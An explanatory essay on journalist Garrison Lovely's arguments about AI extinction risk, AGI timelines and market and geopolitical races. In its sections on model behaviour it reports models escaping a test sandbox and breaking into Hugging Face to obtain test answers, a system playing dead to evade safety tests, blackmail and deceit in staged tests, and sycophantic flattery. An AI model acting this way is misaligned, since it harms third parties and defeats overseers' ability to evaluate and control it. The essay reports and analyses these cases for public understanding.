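# Garrison Lovely's views on AI catastrophe, timelines and regulation

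## Who Garrison Lovely is and why he takes extinction risk seriously

Garrison Lovely is an American freelance journalist who lives in Brooklyn and writes about artificial intelligence (AI) from the political left. He believes the systems the leading AI companies are trying to build could escape human control and might kill everyone. He makes most of his case in three works. The socialist magazine Jacobin ran his cover story "Can Humanity Survive AI?" in January 2024. His newsletter, Obsolete, covers the political economy of AI. His book of the same name, subtitled *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*, was published in September 2026.

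Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most work that people do; OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Lovely prefers to describe AGI as a machine that makes labor, and he calls the industry-wide effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all mental tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to pursue goals worth pursuing. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so it would also be an existential catastrophe if people survived but permanently lost any say over their future.

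### A leftist among the effective altruists

In a 2024 interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, Lovely recalled moving to the left and to effective altruism at about the same time. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence to try to work out how to do the most good, without favoring their own countrymen. Lovely was then a McKinsey consultant on a project for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. After Donald Trump took office, the work turned from personnel management to hiring deportation officers. When a senior partner told the worried team that the firm did execution, not policy, Lovely asked him what would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire. He later told the story in The Nation. The experience clearly bears on how he views AI companies, because he had watched a firm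 full of well-meaning people do what it was paid to do.

Lovely was at first wary of the effective altruists who worried about AI. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) explained that he was giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities for global health and against factory farming, and that the AI problem looked uncertain beside so much avoidable suffering. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* also discloses a past grant from a fund that effective altruists run. His newsletter, Obsolete, now has partial support from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, though it claims complete editorial independence. Some of his funding therefore comes from people who share his central worry.

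### Three camps

Lovely sorts the argument over AI into three camps. The AI safety camp thinks that AGI is possible, perhaps close, and could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The boosters, whose most extreme wing calls itself effective accelerationism, agree that AGI is possible but expect it to bring abundance, and they fear regulation. Their best-known spokesman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, has written that deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed are a form of murder. The AI ethics camp doubts that AGI is near or even feasible. Its members study current harms, such as biased software in courts and lending, workplace surveillance, and systems that make things up.

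This division involves two separate questions: how capable AI will become, and whether that would be good. Lovely complained to the software writer and podcast host Patrick McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, that people keep conflating them. Many on the left distrust Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and so conclude that the technology does not work. Lovely also distrusts them but rejects that conclusion. He agrees with the safety camp and, awkwardly, with Andreessen about capability, and with the left about who should decide. He ended the Jacobin story by describing the real contest as between capitalism and humanity, with the safety and ethics camps on the same side whether they liked it or not.

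By the time of the book, he was calling this position "AI reform". Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Garrison, he described it as a new camp beside the other three. AI reformers reject the idea that a language model is merely a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without meaning. They also deny that the problems of AI have purely technical solutions, and look to governance instead.

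The early AI safety camp was hard for a socialist to join. Lovely concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who did most to found it, has little warmth for the left. Lovely told McKenzie he is now somewhat pleased that Senator Bernie Sanders takes existential risk seriously, while members of Congress who might have been expected to show more interest do not.

### The species argument

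Lovely gives his own shortest statement of the case at the start of an essay he wrote for The Guardian and reposted in his newsletter, Obsolete. He writes that humans wiped out other animals because they were smarter and better coordinated, not because they were stronger or faster, and that in many cases they did so by accident while pursuing something else. A true AGI, he argues, would amount to a new species, one that might quickly outsmart or outnumber us. It might then treat humanity as a minor obstacle, like an anthill on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam, or find us useful, as we do the billions of animals in factory farms.

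Neither comparison requires malice. The ants illustrate extinction, since they die because they are in the way. Farming means more chickens are alive than there would be otherwise, so the farm animal comparison is about their condition, and it illustrates permanent subjection. Together, the comparisons cover both halves of the definition of existential risk.

These ideas came from others, and in the Jacobin story Lovely mostly reported them, alongside the views of doubters. Yoshua Bengio, one of three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI, fears that AI systems with human-level ability could improve themselves and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species. The anthill comparison is Stephen Hawking's. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the danger of extinction.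 He and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that month that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But in the Guardian essay, Lovely makes the species argument himself.

"Outsmart" and "outnumber" describe two routes that rest on different assumptions. The first depends on what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Once an AI system can do AI research as well as the people who built it, it can help design a better system, which can design a still better one, and so on until the result far exceeds human ability. For the second, Lovely asks his Jacobin readers to suppose that a future model, "GPT-7", can do most of a worker's tasks, and that a day of its labor costs a few dollars. Every running copy would then earn much more than it costs, the earnings would pay for more copies, and the digital workforce could reach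 billions without an intelligence explosion. Some of those workers would presumably do AI research, so the second route can also lead to the first.

He asserts the second danger outright. Even if AGI could never surpass human ability, Lovely finds the prospect of an almost unlimited number of human-level agents "terrifying", especially because they would probably be working to make someone money. The case for this danger is stronger than the case for the first, because an intelligence explosion depends on research continuing to yield large improvements as the problems get harder. People already know how to copy software, and chips and electricity limit how many copies can run.

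The analogy has a gap, because natural selection gave every animal species a drive to survive and multiply, while an AI system has whatever dispositions its training produced. Several skeptics raised a version of this objection with Lovely in 2023. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute all told him they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. Lovely granted that a lazy superintelligence might not be much of a threat, but he answered that companies were working hard to make their models act on their own, because customers would pay for it. He added that a perfectly passive system could still do terrible damage if someone misused it, which was enough to worry Bengio. The first answer has held up, since the models of 2026 do long tasks with little supervision.

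An AI system that acts independently won't necessarily act against people. In the Jacobin story, Lovely writes that superhuman agents "ruthlessly optimize for a reward" at the expense of everything else we might care about, but he doesn't argue for this claim. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that accept correction, and a system that did so reliably would not be ruthless in his sense. His case therefore depends on developers failing to build such systems, or succeeding only until the systems become very capable. He does have grounds for expecting failure. Nobody fully understands how deep learning systems work, and Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warned in October 2023 that no one knew how to align AI behavior reliably with complex values.

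### "Just unplug it"

AI also differs from a rival species because it runs on machines that people own, power and can switch off. Lovely's answer to this is the most distinctive step in his argument. He writes that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange or Amazon Web Services, the cloud business that much of the internet runs on.

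Safety researchers usually answer the same objection by arguing that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In Lovely's version, shareholders, customers and governments resist the shutdown, even if the system itself does not, and their resistance grows as more of the economy comes to depend on the model. This also fixes part of the species analogy, because it explains why people would continue to sustain a dangerous competitor.

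A system's great value makes shutting it down expensive and politically hard, and so likely to happen late, but not impossible. Stock exchanges do halt trading when prices fall fast enough, and they can because someone wrote the rules and built the switch beforehand. Lovely's reply is strongest against people who assume that having a plug to pull settles the question. It is closer to a reason for agreeing with those who propose preparing for a shutdown in advance.

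### What the models have done

In 2024 Lovely had only modest evidence that AI systems behave in ways their makers did not want. A program meant to remove sorting errors from a list deleted the list. Another system "played dead" so that safety tests would not detect it. These examples illustrate well how a simple goal can have an unwelcome solution, but a small program that games its score is far from being a threat to anyone.

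He returned to the subject the following year. In an announcement preserved by the newsletter directory Reletter, he said he had written a Bloomberg Weekend essay about AI "scheming", by which he meant blackmail, deceit, hacking and, in some extreme cases, murder. The essay is very probably "AI Models Are Getting Better at Winning, Not Following Rules", a Bloomberg article of 1 August 2025 listed on the website for Lovely's *Obsolete*. The blackmail and killing took place in scenarios that researchers built to see what a model would do under pressure. Such tests can show that a model is capable of choosing a harmful act, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use.

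In July 2026 OpenAI reported a case that was not staged. During a test of their hacking ability, two of its models got out of an environment meant to isolate them, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained the answers to the test. TIME published an essay about the incident, "What OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack Tells Us About AI's Risks", on 4 August 2026, and Lovely confirms in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* that he wrote it. He called the incident the clearest warning shot so far, meaning an event that points to worse ones ahead.

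Lovely noted that OpenAI had not made clear how it had instructed the models, which made it hard to tell whether they had taken their orders too far or had cheated in a dangerous new way. He argued that either way, the incident showed that AI models are unpredictable and that their risks grow with their capabilities. That is true, but the two explanations call for different remedies, and only the second suggests a model that disregards what its makers want. Under either explanation, the incident fits his anthill comparison fairly well, because the models were not hostile to Hugging Face, whose security was simply an obstacle to a high score.

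In September he went further in a Guardian op-ed headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". According to a French translation, *Arrêter l'IA ?* (Lovely, 2026), he had long wondered whether and when humanity would lose control of these machines, and now thought the answer was practically as soon as it became possible. He pointed to Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that had quickly found serious flaws in some of the world's best-protected software. Finding flaws shows capability, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost control. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer, because the models did slip their restraints, but OpenAI could still investigate and report on them afterwards. Loss of control in the full sense, where correction and shutdown no longer work, has not happened, so Lovely's claim depends heavily on the word "started".

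### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Members of the AI ethics camp often reply that concern about existential risk is a diversion. Myers West told Lovely that she saw the existential risk narrative as a way "to take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms. A stronger version of this argument is that the companies spread the fear themselves because it makes their products seem impressive.

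Lovely answered the stronger version by looking at who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Most of the nearly seven hundred signatories were academics, and only one ran a publicly traded company. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed, nor had any Meta executive. He asked why these names were missing if Big Tech wanted to promote the idea. The question is fair for the parent companies, but Altman and the heads of other leading AI labs, whose products were at issue, did sign. Lovely preferred a subtler suggestion from the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, that if technology companies must be the villain of some story, they would rather the story were abstract and set far in the future.

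Some experimental evidence goes against the milder claim that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Lovely told McKenzie about research, done since the Jacobin story, in which people read headlines and arguments about existential risk and about near-term harms. He said the participants started out much more worried about immediate harms, and that reading about existential risk made them more worried about it without making them less worried about harms already occurring. Lovely did not name the researchers or say how many people took part, how large the effect was, or whether it lasted.

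He also acknowledged that members of Congress have limited time and political capital, so attention to extinction could leave them less time for bias. An experiment on readers' opinions cannot settle whether that happens. His other evidence is more relevant. Since the release of ChatGPT, news headlines have mentioned AI bias more often than before, but mentions of existential risk have grown even faster. The ethics camp has thus gained attention, but less quickly than its rivals, which may be why both sides feel aggrieved. In the interview with Greenberg, he partly agreed with the critics, saying that the prospect of everyone's death does tend to dominate the thinking of those who take it seriously, and that safety advocates do in practice put their own issue first.

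### How likely is it?

Lovely has reported many estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that he cites, nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said 15 percent and considered herself an optimist. The philosopher David Chalmers told him that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be worrying. Lovely concluded from the surveys that averaging the experts' estimates might give a few percent or more for extinction, possibly enough to make it the most important problem in the world.

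None of these numbers is Lovely's own, and he has no known estimate. When he told Greenberg that a one percent chance of the world ending within fifty years would justify enormous effort, he was explaining how safety advocates reason. His argument depends only on the chance being too large to ignore, so the lack of an estimate doesn't weaken it much, but it makes his level of alarm hard to compare with other people's.

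Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, is as hostile to the AI industry as Lovely is, but he says flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race. Merchant (2026) wrote *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* after friends began asking him whether they should be afraid. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, declaring that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant added that what the companies are really doing is bad enough, and that the fear of extinction may help the movement against them. He therefore disagrees with Lovely more about fact than about politics, since he accepts that a belief he thinks is false could do some good. But a movement that grew on that belief would be vulnerable if its members later came to agree with Merchant about the facts.

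The following day Merchant (2026), in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, raised a question that troubles many people: if the industry's leaders believe their own warnings, why do they keep building? Lovely had offered part of an answer in Jacobin. He argued that many people became convinced over the decades that AI might wipe out humanity, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them founded companies, so those who thought it wiser not to build AI aren't running the labs.

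McKenzie stands between the two. He counts himself part of the San Francisco technology world and says he has "slightly more than zero worry" about near-term extinction from AI, much as he has about a nuclear war in which AI plays no major part, though he gives no percentage. He still thinks society should invest tens or hundreds of billions of dollars against the danger, which he reckons is three to four orders of magnitude more than it does now. That multiple looks high. Lovely's Jacobin story cites an estimate that $144 million went to AI safety start-ups and nonprofits in 2022, so only the hundreds of billions would be a thousandfold increase. But McKenzie's reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the world already spends on that scale to keep nuclear weapons under control without expecting a nuclear war in any given year. He would treat AI the same way, as a remote danger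 that justifies heavy spending. Lovely doubts that such spending is enough, and in *Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal to effective altruists on behalf of the book, he presents stopping as the only adequate answer.

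## How soon Lovely thinks transformative AI could arrive

Lovely is not known to have given a year for AGI either, or a percentage chance that it will arrive by a certain year. Researchers call such estimates "timelines", whether they are for AGI or for AI with similarly large effects. Lovely thinks AGI might come soon, and that this possibility is enough to act on. He has made a few forecasts about the pace of progress, but he took one back within seven months.

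### What he has said, and when

In his January 2024 Jacobin story, Lovely warned that if progress kept up its recent pace, "we may not have decades" to form a consensus on the danger before acting. He also reported that the people best at building AI believe something stronger, that AGI is "both possible and imminent".

Lovely accepted that progress might stall if developers ran out of good data, a political crisis cut off the supply of chips, or larger models stopped being better. But he argued that nobody knows the limits of current methods, and that confident predictions about technology have a poor record. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI at Meta, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT-3.5 got the example right at once. The episode is good evidence against claims that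 AI will never be able to do something, but it doesn't help predict when transformative AI will arrive.

In June 2024 Lovely predicted that the jump to the next generation of language models would be much smaller than the jump from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. His reasons included rumors from people inside the labs, a shortage of training data, and his impression that models had barely improved in the year since GPT-4. In November he returned to the prediction in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had leveled off. Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns patterns from a huge amount of unlabeled data.

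OpenAI's o1 model offered a way around the problem, because it did better the longer it worked on a question. But Lovely noticed that OpenAI's chart of the improvement used a logarithmic scale for computing and an ordinary scale for performance, so a straight line on it means that equal gains require ever larger amounts of computing. If ten more points on a test took ten times the computing, for example, thirty more points would take a thousand times as much. He therefore thought it increasingly likely that the first systems able to do advanced research would cost more than the scientists they replaced, as cultured meat costs more than meat from an animal. He suggested that the expense might be a "lucky break for humanity", because a shortage of chips and power would slow the climb from AGI to superintelligence. He would bet against progress continuing at the speed of the previous dozen years,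 but not against further progress.

In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, a Current Affairs interview from about the same time, Lovely said that large-scale automation would come "at some point", without giving a date. He conceded that earlier predictions of mass job losses had largely failed, but thought it a mistake to count on such predictions always failing.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI announced o3. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) argued in TIME that progress had not stalled, but that most people could not see it. They had no use for a chatbot that answered graduate-level science questions, and they still met chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". As evidence, he cited SWE-Bench, which tests AI systems on fixing real bugs in open-source software. The best score had risen from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent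 in a year. He also cited METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which had given AI agents and human experts the same machine learning problems. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median expert did better with more time, but even at eight hours the best agents beat more than a third of the experts.

The next day, in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (Lovely, 2025), he wrote "I now think I was wrong" about his remark on marginal improvements, and said that progress was continuing and "maybe even accelerating". His claim that progress was continuing was well founded. As evidence that it might be accelerating, he pointed out that o3 came three and a half months after its predecessor, whereas GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. But a company chooses when to release a model and what to call it, so the gaps between releases are a poor measure of the speed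 of progress.

Lovely also lost some of his evidence. Both pieces cited a paper in which Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT reported that materials scientists discovered 44 percent more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT announced that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. Lovely added a note to the newsletter. TIME later cut the reference but left in the claim it had supported, that there is "some evidence" AI is already accelerating science.

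When Lovely posted the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader offered to bet $10,000 against short timelines, citing a median expert forecast that gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Lovely does not appear to have replied to the offer, and accepting it would have required him to name a year.

### The Class of 2034

Lovely comes closest to giving a date in the spring 2026 post in Obsolete announcing his book. He imagines deep learning as a person born in 2012, the year it "really started working" and a program called AlexNet won an image recognition contest. At six, it struggled to produce a coherent sentence, and at twelve, it could write usable computer programs. At fourteen, it does year-long engineering projects in an hour and solves problems that stumped a scholar he calls the "master of algorithms". Children born in 2012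 will graduate from college in 2034, and he asks what jobs will be left for them.

Lovely does not say that AGI will exist by 2034 or that the graduates will find no work, so quoting that year as his timeline would be wrong. But the question is alarming only if the reader assumes the curve will continue for another eight years.

The past fourteen years justify some of that alarm. One method produced gains in tasks that had seemed unrelated, from recognizing pictures to writing programs. As Lovely told Current Affairs, experts consistently underestimated the pace of progress. Anyone who thinks progress will stop at its 2026 level should have a reason for expecting it to stop there.

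The comparison with a child suggests more than this record can support. People know roughly what a fourteen-year-old will be able to do at twenty-two because billions of others have grown up before, but there is no earlier case of deep learning to learn from. Children also stop growing, so a skeptic could use the same comparison to predict a plateau.

AI's progress has depended on a rapid increase in computing. According to the Jacobin story, the computing used to train AI models had increased about a hundred-millionfold since 2010, doubling roughly every six months. Eight more years at that rate would multiply it by tens of thousands. Better chips and more efficient methods would offset part of the cost, but Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Lovely quoted in 2024, asked whether anyone was really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. The so-called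 scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall", objected in Fortune (2025) that these laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip arguably began to do after decades.

Even if the curve holds, employers may be slow to use what AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues, much as Lovely does, that AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in a few years in many fields, and that the step from expert to beyond the greatest geniuses is smaller. But it also predicts that, in most scenarios, superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, the class of 2034 could graduate into a world with superhuman AI and still plenty of jobs, many of which a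 machine could do.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, opens with a software engineer at an early stage of this process, who still has his job but has lost the authority that came with it. When a hard problem comes up, his colleagues now ask why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's model, which then solves it in minutes.

### Is it a trick?

Lovely has a political purpose in insisting that whether AI is capable is a separate question from whether it is good for the world. A leftist who thinks AI is a fraud has little reason to organize against it. He told McKenzie that almost nobody wants the Obsoleting Project to succeed, and that people let it continue because they haven't noticed it, doubt it will work, or think they can't stop it. Lovely himself claims only that "it might work". He does not accept that AGI is inevitable, so people who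 doubt the project will work trouble him as much as those who think they can't stop it.

While making that claim, he acknowledges that models are "very spiky", brilliant in one respect and "so, so dumb" in another. He sympathizes with people who suspect a trick, because until now anything that used language fluently was also intelligent. In a college course around 2016, he learned about Alan Turing's proposal that a machine able to pass for human in conversation was probably thinking. Models can now do this, and he concludes that Turing's test was not a good measure of general intelligence.

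This concession makes it harder to predict when AGI will arrive. An AI system that beats experts at most parts of a job may still be unable to replace anyone if it does the other parts badly and the employer needs them all. Full replacement depends more on a system's weakest skills than on its strongest, and the tests that impressed Lovely in 2025 mostly measured the strongest.

Lovely has conceded much to those who call AI a bubble. In November 2024 he described the companies as "money pits" and said that every ChatGPT answer costs money to produce, while another copy of Microsoft Word costs almost nothing. But investors can lose money on a technology that works, and he thought governments might keep funding AI if investors stopped, because the cost of a leading model is a "rounding error" to the largest governments. A crash would still affect the timeline, and Lovely had listed both a collapse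 in investment and longer timelines among the likely results if deep learning did hit a wall.

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, thinks AI is badly overhyped. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, which is hostile to his view, quotes a speech he published in December 2025, in which he called AI "just a word guessing program". He said technology executives have to keep the market convinced that their companies will grow until the next bubble comes along. He also said bosses are replacing productive workers with "janky AI", and that nobody will be able to find and rehire most of those workers when the AI is gone. Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, describes him as alert to the "manic circular financing" behind the boom but unworried about an existential threat.

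The claim about word guessing is the weakest part of this argument. A program that predicts the next word across a huge range of texts may have to build some representation of the world they describe, and, as Transformer points out, developers now also train models to reason through problems step by step. In any case, describing how a machine works does not establish what it can do. The literary magazine n+1 made a related mistake in fall 2025, when it said that improvement was already slowing with GPT-5 and would stall. Much stronger models followed within weeks. Lovely had made a milder version of the same error in June 2024.

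Doctorow's point about jobs is better than his critics allow. Transformer finds it absurd that management would fill a role with something that can't do the work. But managers sometimes accept worse work at a lower price, and sometimes they believe a salesman's claims about the product. Workers could lose their jobs to AI that does the work badly years before anyone builds the kind that Lovely fears.

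### Can AI speed up AI research?

The most important question for timelines is whether AI can speed up AI research, since that is how an intelligence explosion would begin. In the TIME essay, Lovely called a system that could automate this research the "Holy Grail" of the AI companies, and he noted that AI was already generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, according to its chief executive. In the newsletter that followed, he borrowed the image of a dashboard from Chris Painter of METR. It has a panel for each danger, such as bioweapons or political manipulation. When one reading rises, people can work on that danger. But if the reading for AI's ability to improve itself rises, the others become unreliable, because the system may soon teach itself to do things it couldn't do when it was tested.

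By 2026 models were doing much more of the programming. McKenzie told Lovely that engineers no longer needed to type code, and that the best software architects no longer looked at what the models wrote. Lovely asked what level of decisions the models could now make. McKenzie replied that they could design a medium-sized shopping site, because that kind of site follows a well-understood pattern, but they still had trouble telling whether a video game was fun. When he made a game of his own, models did most of the coding and he made many of the important engineering decisions. His account supports Lovely's claim about capability and suggests that "word guessing program" is a poor guide to what such a system can do. It doesn't settle the timeline, because one man's experience with websites and games can't show how much faster AI research is going.

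Research also needs computers to run experiments, and making code easier to write doesn't produce more chips. Progress in programming therefore doesn't refute Lovely's 2024 suggestion that hardware might hold back an intelligence explosion. He also saw that the industry was working to remove this limit. Altman used to argue for building AGI early, while there was little spare computing power for it to use in improving itself. In February 2024, Altman began pushing for enormous new data centers. Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that this contradicted the earlier plan.

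The companies are in the best position to know how much faster their researchers now work, but Lovely warned in the same article that the people with the latest information about AI all have "massive financial interests in advancing certain narratives".

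## Why Lovely expects competition to produce too little safety

Lovely's answer to "just unplug it" was that people who had invested in a dangerous system would fight to keep it running. His account of competition begins with why they fund such a system in the first place. In Obsolete, he writes that they hope to get what he calls the Obsoleting Machine, a still unbuilt machine that would produce labor rather than goods or services.

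### A machine that makes labor

Owners have long been able to replace some labor with capital, such as equipment. A farmer with a tractor needs fewer workers but still needs a driver, who can ask for a raise. People also take years to raise and educate, so the supply of labor limits how much an owner can produce. The Obsoleting Machine would remove that limit. An owner who wanted more work done would buy more computing, and the money that once went to wages would go to the owners of the machines, or to their customers if competition forced prices down. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely described a compliant AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, one that could never unionize and would cost only its computation.

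This is why he calls the Obsoleting Project an "inequality engine". People who live on wages would lose the only thing they have to sell, while people who live on investments would gain. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an adapted extract from the book, compares the result to a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which everyone's place depends on the wealth they happened to have when their work stopped being worth paying for. Owners would gain even before the machine was complete, because the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power and gives employers a way to replace strikers.

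Lovely has good evidence that employers want to automate jobs. Bengio told him that the chief executives he talks to will do so as fast as they can. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than a thousand large employers, over 40 percent planned to cut staff through automation by 2030. The evidence that they are succeeding is weaker. The Forum's headline for the same survey was 78 million new job opportunities by 2030. Lovely also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million per employee, while the most valuable companies of recent decades reached $30 million at most. But those valuations reflect investors' hopes, and a small company can be worth a lot without having put anyone out of work. Payroll data are better evidence. Stanford economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in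 just over a year, though employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

The argument also depends on who owns the machines. If the public owned them, or taxed their owners heavily, the same technology could reduce inequality. Lovely would probably agree, since he complains that the wrong people are directing AI for the wrong reasons.

### Technical and normative alignment

Lovely uses the term "Alignment Polycrisis" for four problems that he thinks the usual talk of "the alignment problem" obscures. One is technical alignment, which means getting a machine to do what its makers want. He told Current Affairs that he doesn't believe any technical fix would make an arbitrarily powerful system do exactly as it was told, and that nobody serious thinks anyone has found one.

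Normative alignment means that an AI wants the right things, which matters because a merely obedient AI would also follow bad orders. Lovely observed that authoritarian governments sometimes fall when soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and that perfectly loyal robots would not refuse. Good intentions may not be enough either. Some AI company leaders hope for a world like that of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people enjoy fantastic abundance but are no longer really in control. Lovely compared the people in that world to pets and said he wasn't sure he wanted to be one.

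### How much safety the market pays for

Lovely's central argument is economic. He expects unregulated competitors to do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". That amount is more than zero, since a company will spend money to keep its chatbot from saying something racist. But the research needed to keep control of a very capable system would take up a large share of a company's computing power and its best engineers, and customers would see little benefit from it.

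His main example is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align a superintelligent system. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it then had, but reportedly never delivered it. Within about a year OpenAI had disbanded the team and both its leaders had left, one of them complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety.

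An invented example, not Lovely's, shows how this can happen without anyone being reckless. Suppose a firm could delay a finished model for more safety work, which would cost it 10 units and cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the firm 50 units and society as a whole 10,000. Waiting saves the firm an expected loss of 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, which is far less than 10, so it releases the model. Waiting saves society an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000, or 100, so the public would be better off if the firm waited. The firm and the public can agree about the danger and still want different things, because the firm bears only one two-hundredth of the damage.

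If liability made the firm pay for all the damage, waiting would cost it 10 and save it 100, so it would wait. But a court can't collect more than the firm and its insurers have. With these numbers, the firm waits only if it stands to lose more than 1,000, because one percent of 1,000 is the 10 that the delay costs. Liability is no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

A rule that binds every firm instead reduces what each firm loses by delaying. Suppose 9 of the 10 units lost represent customers who would leave for a rival. If all the firms must wait, none loses those customers, and each firm loses only 1 unit. A firm that broke the rule could still take customers from the others, so the penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating.

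Defenders of the market can reply that the example understates what a disaster would cost the firm and overstates the cost of safety. Safety work can win customers, since no business wants to hand its accounts to an agent that might deceive it, and the added revenue can pay for part of the delay. An accident would bring lawsuits and lost contracts and might ruin the company's reputation, which gives a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars strong reason to avoid one.

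They are right about failures that customers notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which began to flatter users and affirm almost anything they said. The company soon withdrew the update, but only after releasing it. Days earlier, an OpenAI employee had boasted that the company had never shipped an update to the model so quickly, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

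Market pressure is less effective at preventing harm that is hidden or that falls on outsiders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell on Hugging Face rather than on OpenAI's customers. Lovely has also warned that a company could find its model dangerous and then run different tests until it got a reassuring result, and a buyer would have no way of knowing. Making a product more reliable can also make its rare failures more damaging, because people give more responsibility to systems that usually work.

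In a passage from his book that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely attributes both present and future harms to organizations racing to deploy systems they don't understand. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a superintelligence that escapes control. The common cause is plausible, but the remedies work differently. In the chatbot case, the bereaved family can sue, and other companies can learn from the verdict.

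### The race with China

Lovely told Current Affairs that capitalism had driven much of the recent recklessness, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, which gets more frightening between countries. In the geopolitical layer of the Polycrisis, fear of foreign rivals, "often cynically invoked", causes the race it is supposedly a response to.

He made the argument at length in November 2024, after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found AGI mentioned only in the recommendation that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but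 its targets suggested ordinary industrial growth. Lovely compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks said the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, though it turned out to have four intercontinental missiles to the Americans' dozens.

Lovely asked why, if there was solid evidence that China was racing, the commission's report didn't include it. He did not claim that China wasn't racing. The commission may have missed good evidence through carelessness, since his article lists elementary mistakes it made, such as calling OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. The article came out two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, so it is a poor guide to what China is doing now. But it does show that the commission recommended an enormous military-style program without establishing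 that China was racing, which was the program's main justification.

In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, who had found no appetite in China for an AI arms race. People there were confident they could copy an American breakthrough a few years later and sell it more cheaply. If so, an American slowdown would slow China as well, since there would be less to copy. Gwern then asked what the United States would do with AGI if it got there a year ahead. Other countries would know that AGI was possible and would rush to build their own, and it is hard to see how the United States could stop them short of sabotage or war.

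Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answer that a bigger lead gives America more time for safety. Lovely replied that no country can see clearly how far behind its rivals are. He also found it hard to imagine a country racing at full speed to the edge of a "dominant super weapon" and then slowing down to be careful. This is a strong objection to relying on the lead, though it doesn't show that a smaller lead would be safer.

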